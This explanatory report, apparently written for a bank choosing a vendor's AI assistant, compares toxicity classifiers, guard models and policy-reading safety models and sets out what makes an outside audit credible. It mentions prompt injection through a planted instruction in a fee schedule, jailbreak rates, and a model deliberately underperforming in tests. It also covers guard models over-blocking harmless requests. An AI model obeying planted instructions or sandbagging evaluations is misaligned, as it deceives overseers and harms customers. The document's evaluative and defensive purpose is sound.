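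Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more harmful messages. The table applies the invented filter from the bank's bid to 100,000 messages, again including 1,000 harmful ones. The figures calculated above are for a threshold of 0.65.

| Threshold | Harmful messages caught | Harmful messages missed | Harmless messages flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 950 | 50 | 9,900 | 9% |
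| 0.65 | 900 | 100 | 4,950 | 15% |
| 0.80 | 800 | 200 | 1,980 | 29% |
| 0.95 | 500 | 500 | 198 | 72% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.65 catches 100 more harmful messages but adds 2,970 false alarms, or about 30 for each extra harmful message caught. Lowering it further to 0.50 adds 99 false alarms for each extra harmful message caught. That many false alarms may be acceptable if a flag only adds a warning to the chat, but not if it locks the customer's account.

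Developers often publish the area under the curve, or AUC, which does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmless message will score lower than a randomly chosen harmful one. Borkan and colleagues value it because it describes the model itself and does not change with the proportion of harmful messages. For the same reason, the bank cannot use it to predict how many false alarms to expect. The invented filter has an AUC of roughly 0.96, but at a threshold of 0.65 about 85% of its flags are wrong.

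### Three designs

#### Small text classifiers

Perspective and Detoxify are small models that score text on a few attributes. They are fast and cheap to run. Their definition of toxicity comes from the training labels, so changing it means labelling new examples and retraining. Unitary trained Detoxify's three models on data from Jigsaw's public competitions, so they use Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. The first model achieved an average AUC of 0.986 on Wikipedia comments.

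Perspective's last day is 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and Jigsaw is offering no direct help with migration. A vendor whose product uses Perspective needs another filter and cannot simply carry over its old threshold, because two classifiers can give the same score to very different messages. To preserve a point of comparison, Hartmann and colleagues published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets.

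Detoxify can still be downloaded, but its developer, Unitary, warns that the copies on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, give different results from its own library. OpenAI's free moderation service, which uses thirteen fixed categories, is also still available, but Hartmann and colleagues note that OpenAI may change the model behind the name omni-moderation-latest.

#### Guard models with fixed categories

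Guard models such as Meta's Llama Guard write their verdicts as text. According to Mozilla.ai's manual page *Llama Guard*, version 3 receives the conversation and a list of 14 hazards, from violent crimes to abuse of tools that run code. It then writes either "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the codes of the hazards it found. The hazards come from MLCommons, a non-profit industry body.

A guard model can also produce a score. *Llama Guard 3 8B* describes using the probability that the model assigns to its first token as the probability of "unsafe". The vendor can then set a threshold, but the score needs the same calibration check as any other.

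The current version, Llama Guard 4, has 12 billion parameters and, according to Replicate's *meta/llama-guard-4-12b*, examines images as well as text. According to Google's *ShieldGemma*, ShieldGemma 1 is for text and has 2, 9 or 27 billion parameters, while ShieldGemma 2 is for images and has 4 billion. WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2024, judges whether prompts and responses are harmful and whether a response is a refusal. Some guard models use more than two labels. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, for example, labels text "Safe", "Controversial" or "Unsafe", according to Mozilla.ai's page *Qwen3Guard*.

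These general categories would not cover every rule at the bank. For example, Llama Guard has no category for an assistant that quotes last year's overdraft fee.

#### Models that read a policy

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, from October 2025, takes the text to classify and a policy written in ordinary language. According to OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the policy can contain the user's own categories, definitions and thresholds. The bank's policy could prohibit replies that ask for a full card number or promise a refund above £50 without approval. The model writes out its reasoning and then gives a verdict. If the bank changes the limit to £100, the vendor can edit the policy without retraining the model.

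OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* reports that the company trained an internal forerunner of the model by giving it policies and examples to label, and rewarding it for matching the judgements of human experts. With this method, OpenAI can update policies faster than it could retrain a classifier, but each message takes more computing and time. Microsoft's *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* lists two sizes of gpt-oss-safeguard, one with 117 billion parameters and one with 21 billion, of which 3.6 billion are active at once.

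OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a test in which gpt-oss-safeguard received several policies at once and had to classify the text correctly under all of them. The larger version succeeded 46.3% of the time and GPT-5 43.2%, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*. These figures are low partly because the scoring is strict. A model that was right 86% of the time on each of five policies, with independent errors, would get all five right only 47% of the time. Even so, the bank should not assume that a model that accepts a long rulebook will apply it correctly.

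Smaller models now work in a similar way. Mistral's *Shieldstral 1.0* (2026), released as a public preview in August, has 3.8 billion parameters and answers yes or no to a policy question about text or images.

Guard models with fixed categories overlap with models that read a policy. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma also receive their categories in the prompt, so a user can edit the list, although their training focused on particular hazards. Hartmann and colleagues add that whoever writes the policy chooses the definition, and that developers rarely track versions of these prompts carefully. If the vendor uses such a model, the bank needs the exact policy text as well as the model's name.

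| | Small text classifier | Guard model with fixed categories | Model that reads a policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | Perspective (closes 31 December 2026), Detoxify | Llama Guard 4, ShieldGemma 1 and 2, WildGuard | gpt-oss-safeguard, Shieldstral 1.0 |
| Output | A score for each attribute | A verdict, usually with categories | A verdict under the supplied policy, sometimes with reasons |
| Source of the definition | Raters' labels | The developer's list of hazards | The user's written policy |
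| Way to change the definition | Label new data and retrain | Edit the list or retrain | Edit the policy |
| Suitable job at the bank | Spotting abuse of staff | Spotting common hazards such as requests for help with crime | Checking the bank's own rules |

### Checking prompts and checking responses

A prompt check runs before the assistant answers, so it can stop a harmful request from reaching the model. But the prompt may not reveal the customer's purpose. "How do I get into my mother's account?" could come from a thief or from someone with power of attorney.

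A response check examines the assistant's reply, usually before the customer sees it. It can catch a harmful reply to an innocent question, for instance when an instruction planted in a fee schedule has misled the assistant. It generally needs the prompt too, because a reply like "Yes, that's fine" can't be judged on its own. Qwen3Guard runs a prompt check when given only the prompt, and a response check when given the reply as well.

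The prompt check and the response check measure different things, so a vendor should report their error rates separately. If a customer asks for help with fraud and the assistant refuses, the prompt is harmful but the response is not. Using both checks can catch more harm, but it also produces more false alarms. If each wrongly flags 2% of harmless exchanges and their errors are independent, together they wrongly flag almost 4%. Neither check covers what the assistant does through its tools.

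### Whether a guard model needs to write out its reasoning

Many recent guard models write a chain of reasoning before the verdict, which makes them slower and more expensive to run. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) tests whether the reasoning makes verdicts more accurate. Na trained two versions of a small Llama model on the same 127,465 examples, using the same training schedule. The examples came from GuardReasoner, an earlier family of reasoning guard models, and each includes a verdict and a written explanation. One version learned to write the explanation and then the verdict, and the other learned to give only the verdict.

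Na tested the models on 13 public datasets covering harmful prompts, harmful responses and refusals. The measure was F1, which combines precision and the true positive rate:

F1 = 2 × precision × TPR / (precision + TPR)

On a 100-point scale, the version with reasoning scored 81.35 and the version without it scored 81.42. Na also trained LeanGuard, a smaller model of a different type called an encoder, which reads the whole text and assigns the labels in a single step.

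| Model | Parameters | Writes reasoning? | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeanGuard | 395 million | No | 82.90 |
| GuardReasoner-3B | 3 billion | Yes | 82.50 |
| GuardReasoner-1B | 1.24 billion | Yes | 82.05 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, verdict only | 1.24 billion | No | 81.42 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, reasoning and verdict | 1.24 billion | Yes | 81.35 |
| T5-base, verdict only | 220 million | No | 80.02 |
| T5-base, reasoning and verdict | 220 million | Yes | 72.97 |

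LeanGuard needed about a hundredth of the computation that GuardReasoner-1B did. Its small lead is weaker evidence than the comparison between the two Llama versions, because LeanGuard has a different architecture from the other models and a newer base model. T5-base did much better without reasoning, but Na gives this result less weight because T5-base's design may make it harder for the model to write verdicts.

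The reasoning seems to have made little difference because the verdict was mostly settled before the model wrote its explanation. When Na had a reasoning model write several new explanations for each input and took the majority verdict, the verdict changed on only about 5% of inputs. Similarly, the probability of "harmful" estimated from the model's internal state was about 0.67 both early in the explanation and at the end.

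F1 depends on the proportion of harmful items, so a score of 83 on these benchmarks doesn't carry over to a bank where 1% of messages are harmful. The share of harmful items each model caught at a 1% false positive rate is more useful to the bank. LeanGuard caught 44.8%. The reasoning model caught 10.1%, because its scores bunched near 0 and 1 and ranked borderline cases poorly. If those rates held for the bank's 100,000 messages, each model would wrongly flag 990 harmless ones. LeanGuard would catch 448 of the 1,000 harmful messages, which is still less than half, and the reasoning model would catch 101.

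These results apply to models that learned fixed categories from examples, so they do not show whether reasoning helps a model such as gpt-oss-safeguard, which has to apply a policy it may never have seen. Na suggests that the benchmarks may be too easy for reasoning to make a difference, and expects it to help with multi-step rules. A written explanation can also help a person review a disputed decision, even if it did not change the verdict. The bank's refund rules, with their limits, exceptions and approvals, are more complicated than the labels in these benchmarks, so the vendor would need to compare the two kinds of model on the bank's policy.

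## Where toxicity classifiers and guard models fail

Published accuracy figures are averages over large collections of text, so a filter can score well and still block complaints from one group of customers or miss most of the abuse written in one language. The bank therefore needs to know which kinds of text a filter gets wrong, as well as how many errors it makes overall.

### Identity terms and dialects

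Early toxicity classifiers rated harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" as highly toxic. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, traced this to the training data, 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments, so the model learned to treat it as a sign of toxicity. The researchers then added 4,620 harmless passages containing the affected terms, taken from Wikipedia articles. On test sentences that differed only in the identity term, this reduced their measure of how unevenly false alarms fell across terms by 29%, which left most of the unevenness in place. The model's overall quality hardly changed. Adding the same number of random passages did not reduce the unevenness.

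Commercial services have had the same fault. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2024 audit of five of them. On one dataset, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless.

Toxicity classifiers can also wrongly flag inoffensive text because of its dialect. For *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap, Card and colleagues trained a classifier on about 25,000 labelled tweets. It wrongly flagged 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans, and 9.0% of those in English more typical of white Americans. Yet its accuracy was higher on African American English, at 94.3% against 87.5%, because raters had labelled nearly all of the tweets in that dialect offensive. A buyer who compared only accuracy would have concluded that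 the classifier worked better for Black users.

Some of the bias came from the labels. Sap and colleagues asked a new group of raters whether tweets in African American English could offend anyone. Raters who saw only the text answered "yes" 42.5% of the time, compared with 33.1% for those whose instructions mentioned the dialect. Mentioning the dialect helps only developers who are still collecting labels. A vendor with a finished classifier can change its threshold. But *How AI Fails* (2025), which found dialect bias in an open classifier from Unitary, points out that one group still gets more false alarms at every threshold.

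Newer models have different weaknesses. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) asked four general language models to detect hate speech in 421 sentence templates, each filled in with the names of seven groups. With the same wording for every group, the differences in false alarms between groups largely disappeared. Most of the apparent differences came from slurs that some communities have reclaimed, because the wider test set includes such slurs for only some groups.

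One model, Hy4 Preview, missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups, and usually explained the ones it missed as personal dislike. Wang and Song then gave the models they tested a definition of hate speech that names sex as a protected characteristic. Hy4's gap for women narrowed only to 6.7 points, a change small enough to be due to chance. The definition did not mention immigration status, and Hy4's gap for immigrants grew from 2.9 to 6.7 points. A vendor that edits a filter's policy to fix one fault should therefore repeat all its tests, including those the filter used to pass.

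### Disagreement among raters

Every accuracy figure depends on labels, and raters often disagree about them. In Sap and colleagues' experiment, pairs of raters agreed 76% of the time on whether a tweet could offend someone (kappa = 0.48).

Toxicity labels also depend on who assigns them. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) cites a 2022 study in which raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to call anti-Black language toxic and more likely to call African American English toxic.

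One remedy is to recruit raters from the community concerned and keep all their answers. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) used 300 posts labelled this way. Each post contains one of three slurs, and at least five members of the relevant community judged whether the writer was reclaiming the word or attacking people with it. The paper compared these judgements with classifications from four moderation models, four general language models and Perspective. No system reliably agreed with the community raters, and all did worst on language that Black communities have reclaimed. Adding definitions to the prompt changed the models' explanations more than their decisions.

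The comparison is unfair to some of the systems. WildGuard, for instance, classifies requests made to chatbots, but the researchers counted its "harmful" label as a judgement that the slur was an attack. Still, a vendor might well use such a model to screen customers' messages, and the mismatch would then affect those customers. The bank could have its complaints staff label a sample of messages, and ask for the filter's results on those the staff disagreed about.

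### Missing context

Some messages are impossible to judge from their words alone. Sabadin and colleagues give the example of "don't tell your mum about our chats", which could come from a stranger grooming a 13-year-old or from an older sibling planning a surprise.

Models can also misjudge context that is in the text. In Wang and Song's test, MiniMax M3.1 Flash flagged 27 of 173 statements that quoted hate speech to challenge it. Its explanations often described the words as quoted but still gave them as the reason for the flag.

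A filter that relies on abusive words misses abuse that doesn't contain them. In the 2025 audit by Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective missed 20.9% of the toxic comments in Civil Comments, a dataset labelled by Perspective's developer, Jigsaw. It missed 75.4% of those in ToxiGen, a partly machine-written collection in which the hate is mostly implied. Amazon's service missed 8.1% and 51.9%, respectively.

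Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026) point out in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* that harm can also build up over a conversation in which each message looks acceptable. Someone might collect one small detail per message until they know enough to impersonate an account holder. The researchers propose a second model that checks each draft reply against written rules, taking the whole conversation into account, and can block the reply or request another. They have used this design in home therapy for autism and in schools, but acknowledge that it offers no absolute guarantee. The bank's vendor could take a smaller step by giving its filter the last few messages and the customer's login status.

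### Languages other than English

Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems, ranging from a keyword list to two recent multilingual guard models, in eleven languages. The test cases pair hateful statements with harmless ones that share the same words, such as a slur used in an attack and in solidarity. The researchers compared each system's AUC with the accuracy of an individual native speaker, which favours the systems because AUC does not depend on choosing a good threshold. Even so, the AUC was lower than the native speaker's accuracy in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language.

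More capable systems did better in nine of the languages but stayed close to guessing in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters, so the gap between the best-served and worst-served languages grew. Two of the three researchers work for the company Tuteliq, but they used public test sets and open systems, so others can check the result.

False positive rates alone can make a filter seem to work well in a language it handles poorly, because a filter that flags nothing has no false positives. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) reports that the 27-billion-parameter version of ShieldGemma flagged none of a set of misinformation prompts in Igbo, a Nigerian language. It flagged only 6% of the English prompts, so it was a poor misinformation filter in English too.

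Developers have responded by training on more languages, often with machine translations of English examples. Qwen3Guard's developers report that it covers 119 languages. Coverage does not establish accuracy, however, and Sabadin and colleagues recommend publishing the gap between the best and worst languages as a headline result. They warn that the raw gap overstates the real differences, because some of it is due to chance. If a filter catches 80% of harmful messages in each of eleven languages, and the vendor tests 200 messages in each, the best and worst results will still differ by about nine points on average. The bank would learn more from one adequate sample in Polish, labelled by Polish speakers, than from a long list of supported languages.

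### Blocking harmless requests

A filter that reacts to alarming words will also block innocent questions that contain them. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) measured both this error and missed attacks in ten publicly available guard models, using 935 harmful and 510 harmless English prompts. The best model overall, Qwen3Guard-8B, caught 82.0% of the harmful prompts and allowed 91.2% of the harmless ones. If it allowed the same share of the bank's 99,000 harmless messages, it would wrongly block about 8,700 of them.

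Other models struck a very different balance. Llama Guard 3 8B allowed 97.3% of the harmless prompts but caught only 21.8% of the harmful ones. The smaller Llama Guard 3 1B caught 57.6% but allowed only 64.1% of the harmless prompts. How a user words the instructions to a guard model can also affect its accuracy. ShieldGemma-2B's overall accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3% across seven instruction formats, while Qwen3Guard's varied by only one percentage point.

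Two models sometimes answered the prompt as a chatbot would instead of giving a verdict. NVIDIA's Nemotron guard model did this in 13.6% of its responses and IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B in 11.1%. The vendor has to decide how its software handles a missing verdict. Treating it as "safe" lets attacks through, while blocking the message adds false alarms.

Developers try to reduce excessive blocking by training on a wider range of harmless examples. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Nandwana, Lim and colleagues, 2025) describes Roblox Guard, a guard model for the games platform Roblox. Its training data included about 174,000 machine-written exchanges, roughly a third of them harmless. On XSTest, a benchmark that tests for unnecessary blocking, it had an F1 of 86.4, compared with 77.1 for a version trained without those exchanges. The harmful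 exchanges may also have contributed to the improvement.

### Familiar prompts and new ones

Young's test set combined 1,300 prompts from public collections with 145 written for the study. Qwen3Guard's accuracy was 91.0% on the public prompts and 33.8% on the new ones. Young gives separate figures for nine of the ten models, and all nine did worse on the new prompts.

These figures need adjusting because about 38% of the public prompts were harmless, but only 7% of the new ones were. A model that allows almost everything gets all the harmless prompts right, so its accuracy falls on the new set even if it detects attacks equally well in both. The estimates below use Young's totals to work out roughly what share of harmful prompts each model caught. They assume that each model was as accurate on the ten harmless prompts in the new set as on harmless prompts overall. Even if a model got all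 ten wrong, its estimate for the new prompts would rise by at most about seven points.

| Guard model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful caught, public (estimate) | Harmful caught, new (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91% | 30% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 85% | 38% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 83% | 44% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 49% | 23% |
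| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 49% | 19% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 59% | 50% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 33% | 25% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 50% | 49% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19% |

After this adjustment, Llama Guard 3 8B's 26-point drop is close to zero, and the model appears to have been equally weak on both sets. The drops for the three best models remain very large. The two models that caught the most new attacks, Llama Guard 3 1B and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, also blocked the most harmless prompts. Their good results on new attacks may be due more to frequent blocking than to a better ability to tell attacks from harmless prompts.

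A large drop suggests that a model saw the public prompts, or very similar ones, during training. Memorising a prompt would help it on the benchmark but not with a real attacker's new wording. *GuardNet* (2026) reports an extreme case in which the detector protectai-v2 had a perfect F1 on a benchmark that overlapped with public data, but an F1 of zero on JailbreakBench's prompts, which came out after the detector was released. Young counted JailbreakBench among the public collections, so a benchmark can be new to one model and familiar to another.

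Developers usually build a guard model by further training a general model, which may already have been exposed to the test prompts. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found that some general models could reproduce complete test questions and answers from public benchmarks. A developer could therefore keep test prompts out of its own training data and still start from a model that had memorised them.

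A gap does not prove exposure, though, because the new prompts could be harder. Young acknowledges favouring kinds of attack that seemed likely to succeed. Some of the new prompts also concerned things like a shop's refund period, which a general list of hazards may not cover. With only 145 prompts, each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. A fairer test of exposure would compare old and new prompts of the same kind and difficulty.

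The cause matters less to the bank than the result, because its attackers will not limit themselves to public prompts. The bank could write a few hundred test messages of its own, including harmless ones, and keep them private until the bids are in. It should replace them for the next round, because the vendor may log every message it receives.

### A policy the models had not learned

A guard model can also do badly because the buyer's rules differ from those it learned. Roblox forbids general harms such as threats and hate speech, but it also has narrower rules against directing users to other platforms or soliciting donations. Nandwana and colleagues built a test of 2,872 exchanges under this policy and used labels that at least two of three experts agreed on. The table gives F1 scores on this test and on HarmBench's replies. BingoGuard and NemoGuard are two other guard models.

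| Model | HarmBench | Roblox's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Roblox Guard 1.0 | 85.7 | 79.6 |
| GPT-4o | 83.5 | 66.3 |
| ShieldGemma | 84.8 | 55.5 |
| BingoGuard | 86.4 | 25.9 |
| NemoGuard | 78.6 | 23.6 |
| WildGuard | 86.2 | 15.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 84.9 | 3.5 |

All seven models score within eight points of one another on HarmBench, but four of them have an F1 below 30 on Roblox's policy. About 31% of the exchanges in the Roblox test break the rules, so a filter that flagged every exchange would have an F1 of 47. The four lowest-scoring models must therefore have missed most of the violations.

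The researchers work for Roblox and were testing their own model, Roblox Guard, on their own policy. They had generated much of its training data by giving a language model the policy document. Without that data, Roblox Guard's F1 fell to 20.3, in the same range as the models it had beaten. Most of its lead therefore came from training on the policy, not from being better at recognising harm in general.

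That result is encouraging for a vendor willing to do the same work by generating examples from the bank's policy on refunds, passcodes and account details, training a guard model on them, and having the bank's staff label a separate test set.

### When the filter is also the judge

All these failures are harder to see if the vendor uses its own filter to score its tests. Suppose the assistant produces 1,000 harmful replies during red teaming, and the filter blocks 900 and misses 100. The vendor then uses the same model, at the same threshold, to judge the 100 it missed. The model gives them the same scores as before and passes them all, so the vendor reports a leak rate of 0% when the true rate is 10%.

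If the judge raises no false alarms,

reported leak rate = filter's miss rate × share of those misses that the judge catches

If the judge catches 90% of the filter's misses, the reported rate would be 9%, close to the true rate, but if it catches only 30%, the reported rate would be 3%. The judge's overall accuracy is not enough to predict how many misses it will catch, because it may be much less accurate on the replies the filter missed. Running the same model at a lower threshold exposes some borderline misses, but not harmful replies that the model scores near zero.

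Using another company's model as the judge helps only if it makes different mistakes. In Wang and Song's experiment, all four models were wrong about the same 26 items, 9.5 times as many as independent errors would produce. In 24 of these, the models flagged abuse that the benchmark does not count as hate speech, such as insults to an individual. Those errors reflect a shared definition of hate speech, not missed harm, but they show that agreement among four models is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent judges.

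Reviewers can estimate how many harmful replies a filter misses by reading a random sample of the replies it passed. Suppose the filter in the example also passed 400 harmless replies, so that 100 of the 500 it passed were harmful. A random sample of 300 would contain about 60 harmful replies, which gives an estimate of 100 missed in total, plus or minus about 15. The reviewers should not see the filter's scores, which might influence them.

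The same method works poorly on live traffic. At a threshold of 0.65, the bank's hypothetical filter passes 94,150 of 100,000 messages, and only 100 of those are harmful. A random sample of 300 of those passed messages would have about a 73% chance of containing no harmful ones. The vendor can improve the odds of finding some by having people read a larger share of the messages that a second model flags as suspicious, along with some that it doesn't flag. It then has to weight the results by the number of messages in each group, or its estimate of how many harmful messages got through will be far too high.

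### Imperfect filters as one layer

A filter with serious weaknesses can still be useful. Suppose the assistant resists 95% of attacks, so that 1,000 attacks produce 50 harmful replies. A filter that catches 90% of those replies lets five through, and even one that catches 40% lets only 30 through. Young cites WildGuard's developers, who reported that adding the filter reduced successful jailbreaks from 80% to 2.4%. WildGuard performed much worse on Young's new prompts, which suggests that it could help far less against unfamiliar attacks.

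The filter will often do worse on attacks that beat the assistant than on attacks in general, since a disguise that fools one language model may fool another. Multiplying the two rates, as a bid might do, assumes that it does equally well on both. The vendor should send the same attacks through the complete system and count what reaches the customer, then repeat the test with the filter off to see how much it contributes. The attacker in these tests should be able to adapt to both layers.

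Each layer also has to receive the traffic it is supposed to check, including any emails the assistant sends. Ramnauth and colleagues note that the combined protection depends on how reliable each check is. More layers bring longer waits and more false alarms, so the vendor should report the share of harmless conversations that the whole system interrupts.

Layers are most useful when one of them does not depend on interpreting language. If the bank's refund system rejects any payment above £50 without staff approval, a persuasive message that gets past both the assistant and the filter still cannot change the limit.

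## What makes an outside assessment an audit

The bank's vendor can run every test described so far on its own assistant and then choose which results go into its bid. An audit should limit that choice. But vendors and testing firms use the word "audit" for anything from a week of attacks on a chatbot to a long inspection of a company's records, so the bank can't tell from the word alone what an assessor did.

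*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. The purpose is to assure others that the organisation's statements are accurate or that it meets applicable standards. The paper concerns companies that develop frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best, but much of its analysis also applies to ordinary vendors. Some of its contributors work for organisations that carry out AI assessments, such as METR and Apollo Research, and so have a stake in the demand for them.

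### The elements of an audit

An auditor must start from criteria that are specific enough to check, and "the assistant is safe" is too vague. If the vendor chose both the criteria and the measurements, the auditor might confirm only that the assistant passed an easy test, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to choose their own.

The assessor has to be independent of the vendor, and belonging to a different company is not enough. The bank needs to know about fees, shareholdings, earlier consultancy work and any prospect of future contracts.

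Few firms have all the skills an audit requires. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) separates two kinds of expertise. Technical evaluators understand how models behave and how attackers work, while assurance professionals know how to examine governance, internal controls and records. Neither background qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system. An audit of the bank's assistant would need one person who can plant an instruction in a fee schedule and another who can trace who approved each payment in the refund system's records.

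Even a skilled assessor is limited by the evidence they can access. An assessor who sees only the chat window may discover that the assistant leaks a customer's account balance, but not whether the vendor already knew. Finding that out requires the vendor's incident records and complete test logs, including runs the vendor left out of its bid.

The scope states which version, configuration, uses and risks the assessor examined. Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to draw a conclusion about a whole system or company from one part of it. A vendor would invite this error if it quoted an audit of the developer's model to support its finished assistant.

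Finally, the auditor must reach and report a conclusion. If the report only lists weaknesses, the bank has to decide for itself whether the assistant met the criteria. Brundage and colleagues recommend that a report give its scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. The audited company should be able to correct factual errors but not unduly influence the conclusions. Outsiders may receive only a summary or a redacted copy, in which case the bank should ask who prepared it.

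### Three borderline cases

Suppose a consultancy designed the assistant's refund limits and monitoring, and the vendor now hires the same consultancy to assess whether they work. It has excellent access and knows the system better than any newcomer could, but a bad result would embarrass it. Desai argues that an assessor in this position deserves scrutiny. Even an honest consultancy may not think to test for a kind of fraud that it did not foresee when it designed the controls. The consultancy could still explain the controls to an auditor from another firm, but it should not write the audit's conclusion.

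A tester whom the vendor pays is harder to classify. For example, a security firm might charge the vendor £40,000 to attack the assistant for two weeks. The fee gives the firm a reason to please the vendor. This is much less of a problem if the firm receives a fixed fee, chooses its own methods and sends its full report to the bank than if the vendor can withhold the final payment, stop a line of testing or rewrite the findings.

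Even under the better contract, a list of 14 weaknesses is only a red-team result. To make it an audit, the firm would also have to report whether the assistant met stated criteria, such as "no refund above £50 without staff approval".

Promptfoo, the test generator, is a different case because it is a tool rather than an assessor. On 9 March 2026 OpenAI announced that it had agreed to buy the company, subject to the usual closing conditions. OpenAI planned to build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for creating and running AI agents, so that customers could test their agents and document the tests in one place. According to the announcement, more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies already used Promptfoo's tools.

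OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo matters most when an outside firm uses Promptfoo to test an assistant built on an OpenAI model. Even if the firm has no ties to the vendor or to OpenAI, the company that trained the model would also own the software that generates the attacks and grades the replies. OpenAI would benefit if that software tested OpenAI's models too leniently, or tested a rival's model in a competing bid too harshly.

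Nothing in the announcement suggests that OpenAI intends this, and favouritism in Promptfoo's public code would be easy to expose. Its cloud service, which writes the attacks, is harder to inspect. Even without favouritism, OpenAI could train its models against the kinds of attack Promptfoo generates, which would make their scores on the tool misleadingly good. An auditor can reduce these risks by disclosing who owns the tool, recording its exact version, repeating some tests with unrelated software and reading a sample of the replies.

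### Why independence makes a report more credible

The usual argument for independent auditors rests on five premises.

1. The bank cannot easily check the vendor's claim for itself.
2. The vendor profits if the bank believes the claim, so it would probably make the claim whether or not it was true.
3. An independent assessor gains nothing from a favourable conclusion.
4. If the claim is false, the assessor will probably discover this.
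5. An assessor who discovers it will report it, and the report will reach the bank.

If all five premises are true, the bank is much more likely to see a favourable report when the claim is true than when it is false, so the report is good evidence for the claim. Independence supports only the third premise and part of the fifth. The fourth depends on competence, access and scope.

An invented calculation shows how much each part contributes. Let p be the bank's initial estimate of the probability that the claim is true. Let m be the chance that the assessor misses a false claim, and s the chance that a problem the assessor does find never reaches the bank, because somebody softens or suppresses it. A false claim then gets a favourable report with probability

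f = m + (1 − m)·s

If a true claim always gets a favourable report, the probability that the claim is true, given such a report, is

p / [p + (1 − p)·f]

The table assumes that the bank starts at 50%.

| Source of the favourable report | Problems missed (m) | Found but not reported (s) | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor, which would report success either way | – | – | 50% |
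| Independent assessor with good access | 20% | 0% | 83% |
| Independent assessor with poor access | 60% | 0% | 63% |
| Compromised assessor with good access | 20% | 50% | 63% |
| The vendor's pick from three independent assessors with good access | 20% each | 0% | 67% |

In this example, poor access weakens the bank's evidence exactly as much as a compromised assessor does. The last row shows the effect of shopping for a favourable auditor. All three assessors are honest, but if the claim is false and their mistakes are independent, there is about a 49% chance that at least one of them will miss the problem. The vendor can then submit that report alone. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement to prevent such shopping. The bank could also require each bidder to disclose every assessment it has commissioned.

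Brundage and colleagues point out that in a market where buyers cannot verify safety claims, a careless company can make the same claims as a careful one without paying for the same precautions. Credible audits would let buyers identify the careful company and reward it.

### Four levels of assurance

Because auditors differ in how much they verify for themselves, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels. At higher levels, the auditor takes less on trust, so the audit usually costs more and takes longer.

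| Level | Trust and access | Coverage | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The auditor relies heavily on information from the company | Mainly the properties of a particular system | The best of current practice, and the recommended starting point for frontier AI |
| 2 | The auditor sees more non-public information and relies less on the company's statements | Risks across the company as well as in its systems | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
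| 3 | The auditor checks more claims directly and makes fewer assumptions | The relevant systems, organisational processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | The auditor can rule out deception serious enough to affect the conclusions | As at level 3 | Not yet feasible |

Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice at level 1 because outside assessors still depend heavily on the companies they assess. Most work only with public information and public products. Developers that share more do so under individually negotiated contracts, and the public rarely sees the terms. These developers can strongly influence when the assessment takes place, what it covers and whether it is published.

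The top two levels face technical and organisational obstacles. To rule out deception, an auditor needs independent ways to confirm how a developer trained a model and used its computers, but the necessary material includes trade secrets and details that would help a thief steal the model. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing some of this material to a few members of the audit team on the company's premises, under a strict confidentiality agreement. For information too sensitive to share this way, they suggest having AI systems analyse or summarise it, although such techniques still need development. A capable model could also deliberately perform badly in tests. The paper therefore recommends funding research and trial audits at levels 3 and 4.

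These levels are for companies that train frontier models or significantly extend their capabilities, so the bank's vendor probably falls outside them. The bank can still apply the idea by asking which statements the auditor verified and which it accepted from the vendor. An auditor who reports that "staff review every refund above £50" may have traced 60 refunds through the payment records, or may only have read the sentence in the vendor's manual.

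### Different purposes for outside assessment

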